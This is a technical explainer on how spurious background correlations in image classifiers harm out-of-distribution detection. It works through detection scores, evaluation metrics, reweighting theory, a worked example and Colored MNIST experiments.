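# Spurious correlations and out-of-distribution detection: how reweighting the training data affects a classifier's ability to flag unfamiliar inputs

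## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the shortcuts that classifiers learn

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even a picture that belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising such pictures, so that the system can withhold its answer or pass the case to a person. The "distribution" is that of the training data, so an input is in-distribution if it belongs to one of the training classes and OOD otherwise. The name goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), in which Hendrycks and Gimpel worried about classifiers that fail silently. For instance, a medical model might give a confident diagnosis in a case that it should have flagged for a doctor.

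A classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds should reject a photograph of a boat on a lake, since a boat is neither. But most of the waterbirds in the training photographs had water behind them, and most of the landbirds had land, so water strongly predicted the label "waterbird". If the classifier relies on that correlation, it treats the boat much like a typical waterbird and labels it "waterbird" with high confidence. This example comes from *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021), one of the two studies that much of the later discussion relies on.

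### From classifier to detector

A classifier with K classes ends in K numbers, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

To turn this into a detector, an engineer needs a score S(x) that tends to be high for familiar inputs, and a threshold λ. The detector accepts x if S(x) ≥ λ and rejects it otherwise. The engineer can set λ without any OOD examples, by running the classifier on in-distribution images and picking the value that accepts a large share of them, typically 95%.

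The oldest of the scores in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \, p(k \mid x)$$

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's confidence in its own answer. The value itself can be misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the exponentials in the softmax, which turn a small difference between logits into a large difference between probabilities. MSP still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits tended to score even higher and detection depends only on the order of the scores. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described MSP as a general-purpose baseline that was not trivial to beat.

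MSP throws away the overall size of the logits. Suppose one image gets logits of 6 and 0, and another gets 10 and 4. The gap is 6 in both cases, so both images have an MSP of 0.9975, although the second produced much stronger evidence for both classes. The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps that information:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

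Familiar inputs have low energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score, which is about 6.0 for the first image and 10.0 for the second. (The original formula also has a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.) Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images that energy separates more clearly than MSP does. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave a CIFAR-10 test image an MSP of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. With the threshold set to keep 95% of familiar images, using energy instead of MSP cut the share of OOD images wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%, averaged over six sets of OOD images.

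Both scores are output-based, meaning they depend on the image only through the logits. The boat can therefore score as a familiar input on both. If water in the picture raises the logit for "waterbird", it also raises the confidence and the negative energy.

Feature-based scores look one step earlier, at the internal numbers r(x) from which the last layer computes the logits. The best known is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) brought to this problem in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The method computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class in the training data and a single covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how the features spread around those means. The score of a new input is its negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

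$$M(x) = \max_c \; -(r(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r(x)-\mu_c)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes the distance relative to the spread of the training data, so a deviation counts for less in directions where ordinary images already vary a lot. A stronger version of the method slightly perturbs the input, then combines distances from every layer of the network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, house numbers as the unfamiliar data, and 95% of familiar images again kept, MSP detected 32% of the house numbers, the plain last-layer distance detected 55%, and the full method detected 96%. Results labelled "Mahalanobis" are therefore comparable only when they use the same layers.

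There is a good argument for detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance rather than probability. Softmax has to divide one unit of probability among the known classes, so it can assign an input far from all of them to one class with near certainty. The input's distance from every class mean would show that it is unfamiliar. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and add that a biased classifier worsens the problem because it has high confidence in an OOD input on a familiar background and low confidence in a genuine class member on an unusual one. But distance doesn't solve the problem if the features themselves describe the background. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that features computed from whole images often do, and that this can raise the rate of false acceptances.

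### How to measure a detector

Studies of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting as half. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

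Suppose a test set has twenty birds and four boats. Ten of the birds score 0.99, nine score 0.90 and one scores 0.60. The boats score 0.95, 0.92, 0.70 and 0.50. There are 80 ways to pair a bird with a boat. The first two boats each score below ten birds, the third below nineteen and the last below all twenty, so the bird scores higher in 59 pairs and the AUROC is 59/80, or about 74%. To accept 95% of the birds, the detector must accept nineteen, which requires a threshold of 0.90. Two of the four boats also pass that threshold, so FPR95 is 50%.

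If the score of one more bird, perhaps a duck standing in a wood, drops from 0.90 to 0.60, AUROC hardly changes, with 58 pairs in order instead of 59. But the threshold has to fall to 0.60 to keep nineteen birds, so a third boat passes and FPR95 jumps to 75%, even though the boats' scores have not changed. FPR95 depends heavily on the least familiar-looking members of the known classes, and when background predicts label, these will often be birds on an atypical background. AUROC covers all thresholds, which makes it steadier but less representative of what a user would experience at any particular setting.

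### Shortcuts, groups and two kinds of unfamiliar input

A nuisance is a property of the input that does not define the label but may correlate with it. In the bird task the background is a nuisance, because a duck is a waterbird whatever is behind it. A spurious correlation is a link between nuisance and label that holds in the training data but can change elsewhere. Its strength, ρ, is the share of each class that appears with its usual nuisance value. At ρ = 0.9, 90% of waterbirds have water behind them and 90% of landbirds have land. With two backgrounds, ρ = 0.5 means no correlation.

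Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples. Nothing in that objective distinguishes a bird's beak from the lake behind it. A small simulation in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a network may rely on the lake even when the beak is enough to identify the bird. The simulation gave a linear classifier one feature that identified the class almost perfectly, with an error rate of about one in a hundred billion, and a second feature that only correlated with the class but was faster to learn because it had a larger scale. It also included 1,200 features of pure noise. Although the first feature was sufficient, the classifier trained with ERM relied mainly on the second and used the noise to memorise the examples that this shortcut got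 wrong.

A group is the set of examples with one combination of label and nuisance, so the bird task has four: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Such a shortcut fails on minority groups, the combinations that are rare in training. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Waterbirds benchmark, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images in its original version show a waterbird on land. In the paper's experiments, an ERM classifier labelled 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

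That failure involves known classes. For unknown classes, it matters whether the nuisance value appeared in the training data. A shared-nuisance OOD input combines an unknown class with a nuisance value from the training data, like the boat on water. A new-nuisance OOD input has an unknown class and an unfamiliar nuisance value, like a cat indoors. Ming and colleagues formalised this distinction and call the two kinds "spurious" and "non-spurious" OOD. The table compares them with the birds that the classifier should accept.

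| Input to the bird classifier | Class | Background | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | known | familiar, usual for the class | accept, answer "waterbird" |
| Waterbird on land | known | familiar, rare for the class | accept, answer "waterbird" |
| Waterbird indoors | known | new | accept, answer "waterbird" |
| Boat on water (shared-nuisance OOD) | unknown | familiar | reject |
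| Cat indoors (new-nuisance OOD) | unknown | new | reject |

Standard tests of OOD detection mostly use inputs like the cat, which are easier because a detector can reject the cat based on the room alone. The boat is probably the more common problem in practice, because anomalies tend to appear where the system already operates. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a factory that wants to catch defective products on its own floor and has little use for alarms about non-defective products in a new setting.

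The second and third rows of the table belong to a different research problem, OOD generalisation, which asks a model to classify known classes correctly under new conditions, whereas OOD detection asks it to reject unknown classes. These demands can conflict. A detector that rejected everything unusual would catch the cat and some of the boats, but it would also reject the duck in the wood, which a model that generalises well should recognise. Ming and colleagues insist on keeping the two problems separate, and the definitions are clearly distinct. Zhang and Ranganath argue that the problems are nonetheless linked in practice, because relying on the background leads a classifier to mislabel the duck and also makes the boat look like a waterbird. On their account, a classifier that no longer relies on the background should do better at both. Whether that link holds, and for which scores,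 is an empirical question.

### Three ways to rebalance training

Reweighting the training data can remove a spurious correlation between the label y and a nuisance z. It multiplies each example's loss by p(y)/p(y|z), which gives rare combinations of label and nuisance more weight and makes the two independent in the weighted data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) study a similar method in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. This method divides each example's loss by the frequency of its group, so every group has the same total weight and the classes are balanced too.

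Subsampling reaches the same balance by discarding examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. It is simple and quick to train, but it can discard most of the data. The smallest group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so balancing the four groups leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. The algorithm of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues shifts weight towards high-loss groups during training, whereas reweighting fixes the weights in advance from the group counts. Under group DRO, a large, hard group can therefore receive more weight than a small, easy one.

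In their basic form, all three methods require the nuisance value of every training example, but they don't require nuisance values once the classifier is in use.

### The two founding studies

Ming, Yin and Li, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted their study in 2021 and presented it at the AAAI conference in 2022. In their main experiment, they trained ERM classifiers on versions of the same task with weaker and stronger correlations between nuisance and label, then measured how well each classifier rejected shared-nuisance and new-nuisance inputs. The tasks were Waterbirds, hair colour in the celebrity photographs of CelebA, and digits on coloured backgrounds. They used ResNet-18, a common image network of moderate size, starting from pretrained weights for the birds and faces and training from scratch for the digits. Their main score was energy, which they compared with MSP,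 Mahalanobis distance and two others. Each result is a mean over four runs with its standard deviation. In a further experiment, they kept the correlation fixed and replaced ERM with group DRO and several methods designed for invariance across backgrounds.

Zhang and Ranganath, at New York University, published at the same conference in 2023 and reversed the earlier design. They held the data fixed, at ρ = 0.7 or ρ = 0.9, and replaced the ERM classifier with a reweighted one. For feature-based scores, they added a penalty on information about the nuisance in the features. Their three tasks closely resemble the earlier ones. They used a four-layer convolutional network for the coloured digits and a pretrained ResNet-18 for the birds and faces. They kept the size of each training set the same at both correlation strengths, so that changing ρ would not also change the amount of data. For reweighted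 classifiers, they chose the checkpoint with the lowest reweighted validation loss. They report AUROC, normally averaged over five random seeds.

The two designs complement each other. If detection gets worse as the correlation grows, and improves when reweighting removes the correlation from otherwise identical data, it is hard to attribute the failure to something else about the images. The absolute scores are not comparable across the two studies, so the reliable comparisons are those within each study, between classifiers tested on the same images. Zhang and Ranganath define the CelebA task by blond hair, where Ming and colleagues used grey, and compute Mahalanobis distance on the last layer's features alone, because the all-layer version usually needs OOD examples for tuning. They also found that the difficulty of Waterbirds varies with the random seed that pairs birds with backgrounds.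 Their error bars usually show one standard error, which for four runs is half the standard deviation that Ming and colleagues report.

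## How reweighting lowers confidence in unfamiliar inputs

Zhang and Ranganath had a theoretical reason to expect that a classifier trained with reweighting would be less confident about a boat on water. Most of their argument rests on a theorem about known classes, but the last step, which extends the argument to unknown classes, is a conjecture.

### Answering from the background alone

ERM classifiers detect new-nuisance inputs, such as a cat indoors, more easily than shared-nuisance inputs, such as a boat on water. From this, Zhang and Ranganath infer that the outputs depend heavily on the background, and that a familiar background can be enough to produce a confident answer. In the extreme case, the logits are nearly a function g of the nuisance z alone:

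$$f(x) \approx g(z)$$

In the bird task, the background z is either water or land, so a classifier that relies only on z has two possible outputs. A duck, a sparrow and a boat all get the same output if there is water behind them, so no score based on that output can separate the boat from the birds. If boats and birds appear on the same mix of backgrounds, their scores have the same distribution and AUROC is exactly 50%.

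Training never fixed the value of g for an indoor background, so the output for the cat may well be less confident.

All of this is inferred from detection scores. Real ERM classifiers usually use both the bird and the background, and how much they rely on each depends on how well it predicts the label and how easily the network learns it.

### Where the weights come from

The weights follow from writing the training distribution as a product. For image x, label y and nuisance z,

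$$p(x,y,z) = p(x \mid y,z)\; p(y \mid z)\; p(z)$$

The spurious correlation is entirely in the middle factor, the probability of each label given the background. Replacing p(y|z) with the plain class frequency p(y) removes it, and the result is the original distribution multiplied by a weight:

$$p_{\perp}(x,y,z) = p(x \mid y,z)\; p(y)\; p(z) = p(x,y,z)\,\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

The symbol ⊥ marks the distribution in which label and nuisance are independent. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, call it the nuisance-randomised distribution and use this derivation in their training method, NuRD. Multiplying each example's loss by p(y)/p(y|z) makes the average training loss an estimate of the loss under p⊥, without requiring any data from p⊥.

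The weights do not change p(x|y,z), so images of waterbirds on land have the same distribution in the weighted data as in the original. The weights also preserve the overall frequency of each class and each background, so a class that is much larger than the other stays larger. This is why Zhang and Ranganath's weights for Waterbirds also balance the classes.

When the dataset records the background of every image, counting the images in each group gives both p(y) and p(y|z). When the nuisance is more complicated, such as all the pixels around the edge of a picture, estimating p(y|z) requires training a second model to predict the label from the nuisance. Puli and colleagues warn that a flexible model can memorise the training set and assign probability 1 to every correct label. Every weight then equals p(y), so with balanced classes all images get the same weight and the correlation is unchanged.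 To prevent this, they split the data into parts and compute the weights for each part with a model trained on the others.

Reweighting cannot help a group that has no training images. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists such missing groups among the failure modes that recent research has begun to examine.

### What the theorem guarantees

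The guarantee concerns a family of distributions that differ only in how the nuisance depends on the label:

$$p_D(x,y,z) = p(y)\; p_D(z \mid y)\; p(x \mid y,z)$$

In the family of bird distributions, water might appear behind 90% of waterbirds in one member and 10% in another. Both have the same class frequencies, and a given kind of bird on a given background looks the same in both. Every combination of label and nuisance (here, the background) must have positive probability in every member. The training distribution belongs to the family, and p⊥ is the member in which the label and nuisance are uncorrelated.

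Puli and colleagues compare predictors by the average log-probability they assign to the correct label. Their baseline ignores the image and always predicts the class frequencies. An ERM classifier can do worse than this baseline on a member of the family where the correlation has reversed. The reweighted predictor p⊥(y|x) does at least as well as the baseline there, provided that under p⊥ the nuisance adds no information about the label once the image is known. This condition holds whenever the image determines the nuisance, as when the nuisance is a lake visible in the image.

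The reason becomes clear from rewriting the predictor. Under that condition, conditioning on z as well as x changes nothing, so Bayes' rule gives

$$p_{\perp}(y \mid x) = p_{\perp}(y \mid x, z) = \frac{p(y)\; p(x \mid y,z)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\; p(x \mid y',z)}$$

Every term on the right-hand side is the same for every member of the family. The predictor never uses p(z|y), the only quantity that changes. Its advantage over the baseline is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure the difference between distributions and cannot be negative.

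If the family is sufficiently diverse, a stronger result holds. The reweighted predictor p⊥(y|x) is then minimax optimal, meaning that its worst-case loss over the family is the smallest among predictors that are ideal for some member of the family. The theorem does not compare it with other classifiers. "Sufficiently diverse" means that, for every member in which label and nuisance are correlated, the predictor that is ideal for that member does worse than predicting the class frequencies on some other member.

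The condition about the nuisance can fail when the input mixes the label and the nuisance. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which one input feature is the sum of the label, the nuisance and some noise, so the nuisance cannot be recovered exactly. This feature rises with the label when the label and nuisance are independent, but it can fall with the label when they are strongly negatively correlated. A reweighted predictor that relies on this feature may do worse than the baseline. The condition is more likely to hold for photographs with clearly visible backgrounds, but not every nuisance is as visible.

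Other work supports the general idea. In their study of overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a simple model with one genuine and one spurious feature, both with Gaussian noise. With unlimited data, minimising the reweighted loss gives the spurious feature a weight of exactly zero. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) collects results for purely spurious correlations and equally frequent classes. In that setting, one predictor is optimal both on balanced data and among predictors whose risk stays constant across the family of distributions, and its output is independent of the nuisance within each class.

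These results describe ideal predictors, but Puli and colleagues also found a large benefit in practice. They combined two collections of chest X-rays so that 90% of the pneumonia images came from one collection and 90% of the healthy images from the other, then reversed those proportions in the test set. ERM classified 37% of the test images correctly, which is worse than guessing. Their reweighted classifier, which they also penalized for nuisance information in its features, classified 61% correctly. They acknowledge that this is far from clinically useful, and the experiment tested only classification.

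### A worked example

A small example makes the connection to detection concrete. Take 1,000 training images, half of them waterbirds and half landbirds, with ρ = 0.9. Among the 500 images with water, 450 show waterbirds, so p(waterbird | water) is 0.9 and p(landbird | water) is 0.1. The weights follow directly:

| Group | Images | p(y)/p(y\|z) | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 450 | 0.5/0.9 | 0.56 | 250 |
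| Waterbirds on land | 50 | 0.5/0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbirds on water | 50 | 0.5/0.1 | 5 | 250 |
| Landbirds on land | 450 | 0.5/0.9 | 0.56 | 250 |

In the weighted data, water is equally common behind both kinds of bird. But each minority image counts nine times as much as a majority image, so the peculiarities of 50 photographs can strongly influence training.

Suppose the classifier has two cues. A semantic cue, some property of the bird itself such as the shape of its feet, points to the right class 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. The background points to the right class 90% of the time in training, or odds of 9 to 1. The two cues are independent within each class, so we can combine them by multiplying their odds.

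Suppose a classifier learns the training distribution perfectly. When a bird's semantic cue and background agree, the odds for the class they indicate are 3 × 9 = 27, which is a confidence of 27/28, or 0.964. When they conflict, the odds are 9/3 = 3 in favor of the class that matches the background, which is a confidence of 0.75. A boat on water has no bird feet and so no semantic cue, but the water alone gives odds of 9, so the classifier is 90% confident that the boat is a waterbird.

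After reweighting, the background has odds of 1, so it no longer affects the calculation. Every bird gets a confidence of 0.75 from its cue, and the boat gets 0.50.

| Input | ERM confidence | Confidence after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Bird, cue and background agree | 0.964 | 0.75 |
| Bird, cue and background conflict | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Boat on a familiar background, no cue | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Cat on a new background, no cue | 0.50 | 0.50 |

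In the last row, we assume the classifier treats an unfamiliar background as no evidence either way. Under that assumption, ERM already detects the cat perfectly, which fits the observation Zhang and Ranganath started from.

In a balanced test set, all four groups of birds are equally common, so cue and background agree for half of the birds and conflict for the other half. Under ERM, the boat ranks below the birds whose cue and background agree and above the rest, so AUROC is 50%. After reweighting, the boat ranks below every bird and AUROC is 100%. FPR95 falls from 100% to zero because both detectors need a threshold of 0.75 to accept 95% of the birds, and the boat passes that threshold before reweighting but not afterwards.

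Reweighting lowers confidence in the boat from 0.90 to 0.50, while confidence in the birds with conflicting evidence stays at 0.75, so these birds no longer rank below the boat. This change in order raises AUROC, which would have stayed the same if every score had fallen by the same amount. Most of the birds with conflicting evidence belong to minority groups, such as a duck in a wood with clearly visible webbed feet. ERM classifies that duck as a landbird with 75% confidence, whereas the reweighted classifier is 75% confident that it is a waterbird, which is correct.

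The result for ERM depends on which birds are in the test set. If the test birds have the same correlation with background as the training birds, 70% of them have agreeing evidence and AUROC is 70%. If the correlation is reversed, only 30% do and AUROC falls to 30%, well below chance, even though the boats and the classifier are unchanged. A detector can therefore score reasonably well on held-out training data but fail when familiar birds appear against unusual backgrounds. After reweighting, AUROC is 100% on all three test sets.

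The example also illustrates the theorem. Always predicting 50% for each class gives an average loss of 0.69, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. ERM has a loss of only 0.28 on the training distribution, but 1.70 if the correlation reverses. The reweighted predictor has a loss of 0.56 in both cases. Reweighting lowers accuracy from 90% to 75% on data that resemble the training set, but it limits the loss when the correlation changes. Experiments on Colored MNIST, where the digits also predict the label only 75% of the time, give similar accuracies.

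### How strong the correlation has to be

A correlation of 0.9 is not necessary for the failure. With no semantic cue, confidence in the boat is simply equal to ρ. At low values of ρ, the semantic cue outweighs the background when they conflict, and the odds for a conflicted bird are the cue's odds divided by the background's odds. The boat overtakes that bird when

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \;>\; \frac{3}{\rho/(1-\rho)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \left(\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)^2 > 3$$

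Detection fails once the square of the background's odds exceeds the cue's odds, which happens here at background odds of about 1.73, or ρ ≈ 0.63.

| ρ | Bird, agreeing evidence | Bird, conflicting evidence | Boat | AUROC, balanced test | Accuracy, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 50% | 75% |
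| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 50% | 50% |

The first row also describes a reweighted classifier at any value of ρ. AUROC drops abruptly from 100% to 50% only because the example has so few possible scores. It would decline gradually if the cues varied in strength, as they do in real photographs.

The row for ρ = 0.7 is the most worrying. The background raises the model's confidence on the boat above its confidence on half of the birds, but a developer who checked only accuracy would miss this. The semantic cue still decides every answer, so accuracy on the balanced test set is as high as it would be after reweighting. In this model, accuracy does not fall until ρ exceeds 0.75, so there is a range in which the correlation ruins detection without lowering accuracy.

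With a more reliable cue, the failure starts at a higher ρ. If the cue is right 95% of the time, the classifier becomes more confident about the boat than about the conflicted birds at ρ ≈ 0.81. At 99%, this happens at ρ ≈ 0.91, and with a perfect cue it never happens. This is a problem because the cue is nearly perfect on Waterbirds.

### Why a perfect cue does not prevent the problem

In Waterbirds, the bird's body determines the label, and in CelebA, the hair does. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that for such tasks the ideal predictor on the training data already ignores the background. The odds calculation above therefore cannot explain why ERM relies on the background in these datasets, and the explanation has to come from how networks learn.

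Their 2023 paper reproduces the problem with a linear classifier, 1,000 training examples and 300 features. One feature determines the label perfectly. Another matches the label only 90% of the time but is ten times larger in scale, and the rest are noise. The classifier gets every training example right, yet it scores below 40% on test data where the larger feature's correlation with the label is reversed. An earlier simulation by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues showed a similar preference for the larger feature. The 2023 setup has fewer features than examples, so excess parameters cannot fully explain the failure.

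The cause is a bias towards large margins. When some classifier can separate the training data perfectly, ERM with the usual loss drifts towards the one with the smallest weights that keeps every example a set distance from the boundary. Using the larger feature takes very little weight but gets the minority examples wrong, which the classifier can fix by fitting the noise in each one. This combination takes less weight than relying on the perfect feature, but it does worse than chance on new minority examples because their noise is different.

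Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, describe a similar effect, which they call geometric skew. They also identify a statistical skew, which arises early in training. The first updates push the classifier towards anything correlated with the label, including the background. Later updates could undo this, but they shrink as the loss falls, so the correction can take an extremely long time. To isolate statistical skew, they built a dataset with every image in both a majority and a minority version, then duplicated the majority versions until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no information, but networks trained on them relied more on the spurious feature.

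Reweighting should remove the statistical skew in that experiment but not the geometric skew. Giving each of ten duplicates a weight of one tenth exactly cancels the duplication, but changing an example's weight does not move it relative to the boundary. This is one reason weights sometimes fail to change a large network.

The worked example therefore describes how trained networks behave better than it explains why. A network trained on Waterbirds acts as if the bird were an imperfect cue, which has the same consequences for the boat as in the example. The threshold of 0.63 probably won't apply to trained networks.

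### From robust classification to detection

In the final step of their argument, Zhang and Ranganath claim only that a robust predictor "is more likely to succeed" at detecting shared-nuisance inputs, and they offer no proof. The claim does not follow from their theorem, because every distribution in the theorem's family contains only known classes. Two classifiers that agree on every possible bird image satisfy the guarantee equally well, even if they respond differently to images of boats.

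A classifier could identify the bird if there is one and otherwise fall back on the background. It would be perfectly accurate on birds at any correlation strength, but it would also label a boat on water as a waterbird with complete confidence. The guarantee does not exclude this classifier, because it rules out only classifiers that use the background alone. Reweighting does not reward the fallback, since the background has no predictive value in the weighted data, but it penalises the fallback only through training images in which the bird is hard to make out. If every training image shows a clear bird, the loss is the same with or without the fallback.

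The example also assumed that the boat triggers no semantic cue. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives this some support. It proposed that deep networks detect novelty by the absence of familiar features, and a boat has no feet or feathers. Other unknown objects can trigger semantic cues. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new classes that resemble the training classes so closely that a classifier confidently confuses them.

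Suppose half of the unknown objects trigger the cue as strongly as real birds do. After reweighting, these objects get a confidence of 0.75 and tie with every bird, while the other half still get 0.50. AUROC is then 75% instead of 100%. If a share q of the unknown objects triggers the cue, AUROC is 1 − q/2, which falls to chance at q = 1. Reweighting still helps whenever q is below 1, because ERM stays at 50% for every q (assuming the false cues are as likely to agree with the background as to conflict with it). But reweighting can only remove the resemblance that comes from the background, so a decoy duck on a lake is still hard to flag.

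Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Output-based scores measure uncertainty about which known label is correct, not about whether any of them is. A classifier of cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane if the plane has the features that separate the two animals. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, output-based scores had an average FPR95 of over 60%, even though no one had introduced a spurious correlation.

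Detectors also make the opposite error, flagging known inputs whose class is uncertain for good reason. Li and colleagues tested how well output-based scores separate ImageNet photographs with several possible correct labels from images of unknown classes, and found an AUROC of only about 60%. Reweighting could make this separation harder. If one bird in ten is so badly hidden that it gives no cue, ERM assigns it the background's confidence of 0.90, but the reweighted classifier assigns it 0.50, the same as the boat. AUROC remains high at 95%, but the threshold must fall to 0.50 to accept 95% of the birds. Every boat then passes, so FPR95 is 100%. The reweighted classifier's low confidence in the hidden bird is justified, since the background does not determine the bird's class, but a detector cannot distinguish this uncertainty from the classifier's uncertainty about the boat.

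The theory supports MSP more directly than the energy score, although both are computed from the classifier's outputs. The theorem concerns the probabilities p(y|x), which, unlike energy, do not reflect the overall level of the logits. Two reweighted classifiers could therefore assign the same probabilities to every image and still rank birds and boats differently by energy.

Reweighting helps feature-based scores even less. It encourages the last layer to ignore the background but does not require the network to remove the background from its features, so Zhang and Ranganath add an independence penalty for that purpose. Reweighting also does not make the network learn what distinguishes a boat from a bird. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that training shrinks features that do not help to separate the known classes, and so discards information that could have revealed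 an unknown one. Li and colleagues give an example that involves no background correlation. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

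## Colored MNIST: when colour predicts the label better than the digit

The worked example gave a classifier two cues of known reliability, and coloured digits come closest to reproducing that situation with a real network. MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, so experimenters can add colour in any proportion and know exactly how well it predicts the label. Both founding studies did this and gave their datasets nearly the same name. However, the digit always determines the label in Ming and colleagues' version but agrees with it only 75% of the time in Zhang and Ranganath's, which changes what the results mean.

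### Two datasets with nearly the same name

Ming and colleagues put the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds, usually red or purple for zeros and green or pink for ones. The parameter r is the share of a class that appears on each of its two usual colours. At r = 0.45, 45% of the zeros are on red, 45% are on purple, and the remaining 10% are split between green and pink. The share on either usual colour is ρ = 2r, so the study's three values of r, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, correspond to ρ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The correlation at r = 0.45 is strong, since nine out of ten images with a red background show a zero (if zeros and ones are equally common). They went no higher because the task is so simple that a network would pick up a stronger colour cue too easily.

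Zhang and Ranganath adapted a dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues published in 2019. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes the original, in which digits below 5 get one label and the rest get the other. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, and the colour matches the resulting label in 90% of the training images. Because of the flipping, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, at 90% against 75%. The original assigns all ten digits to a class, which leaves none to serve as unfamiliar inputs, so Zhang and Ranganath kept only 0 and 1 as known digits. A quarter of their images have a label that contradicts the digit, so a zero may be labelled class 1, and only its colour hints at this.

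| | Ming and colleagues | Zhang and Ranganath |
|---|---|---|
| What has the colour | the background | the digit |
| Colours | red, purple, green, pink | red, green |
| Digit agrees with label | always | 75% of the time |
| Shared-nuisance OOD inputs | digits 5–9 on red and green | digits 2–9 in red and green |

### Clean labels: detection gets worse while accuracy stays the same

The table gives Ming and colleagues' results for ERM classifiers with the energy score. The new-nuisance figures are averages over three sets of textures and photographs.

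| ρ (r) | FPR95, shared-nuisance | AUROC, shared-nuisance | FPR95, new-nuisance | Accuracy on known digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (0.25) | 5.4% | 98.3% | 0.2% | 99.98% |
| 0.7 (0.35) | 13.5% | 94.9% | 0.4% | 99.99% |
| 0.9 (0.45) | 30.5% | 86.7% | 7.6% | 99.97% |

With no correlation, the detector accepts only 5.4% of the unknown digits, so a 5 or an 8 seldom looks enough like a 0 or a 1 to be accepted. The increase to 30.5% most likely comes from colour, since the digits stayed the same. The 30.5% figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points over four runs, but the rate clearly increased.

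None of this shows in the accuracy. At ρ = 0.9, a classifier using colour alone would get at least 10% of the test images wrong, whereas these classifiers got 0.03% wrong. The digit must have determined almost every answer, even for zeros on green.

In the worked example, this could happen only if the semantic cue was imperfect, but here it is very nearly perfect. Colour apparently made the networks more confident in cases where it did not change their answers. Explanations based on how networks learn fit this result better than the odds calculation does.

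The results for new-nuisance inputs also differ from the example, which assumed that an unfamiliar background provides no evidence either way. If that were true, these inputs would remain easy to detect at any ρ. One possible reason for the rise to 7.6% is that the photographs' colours were not entirely new, since photographs contain plenty of reds and greens.

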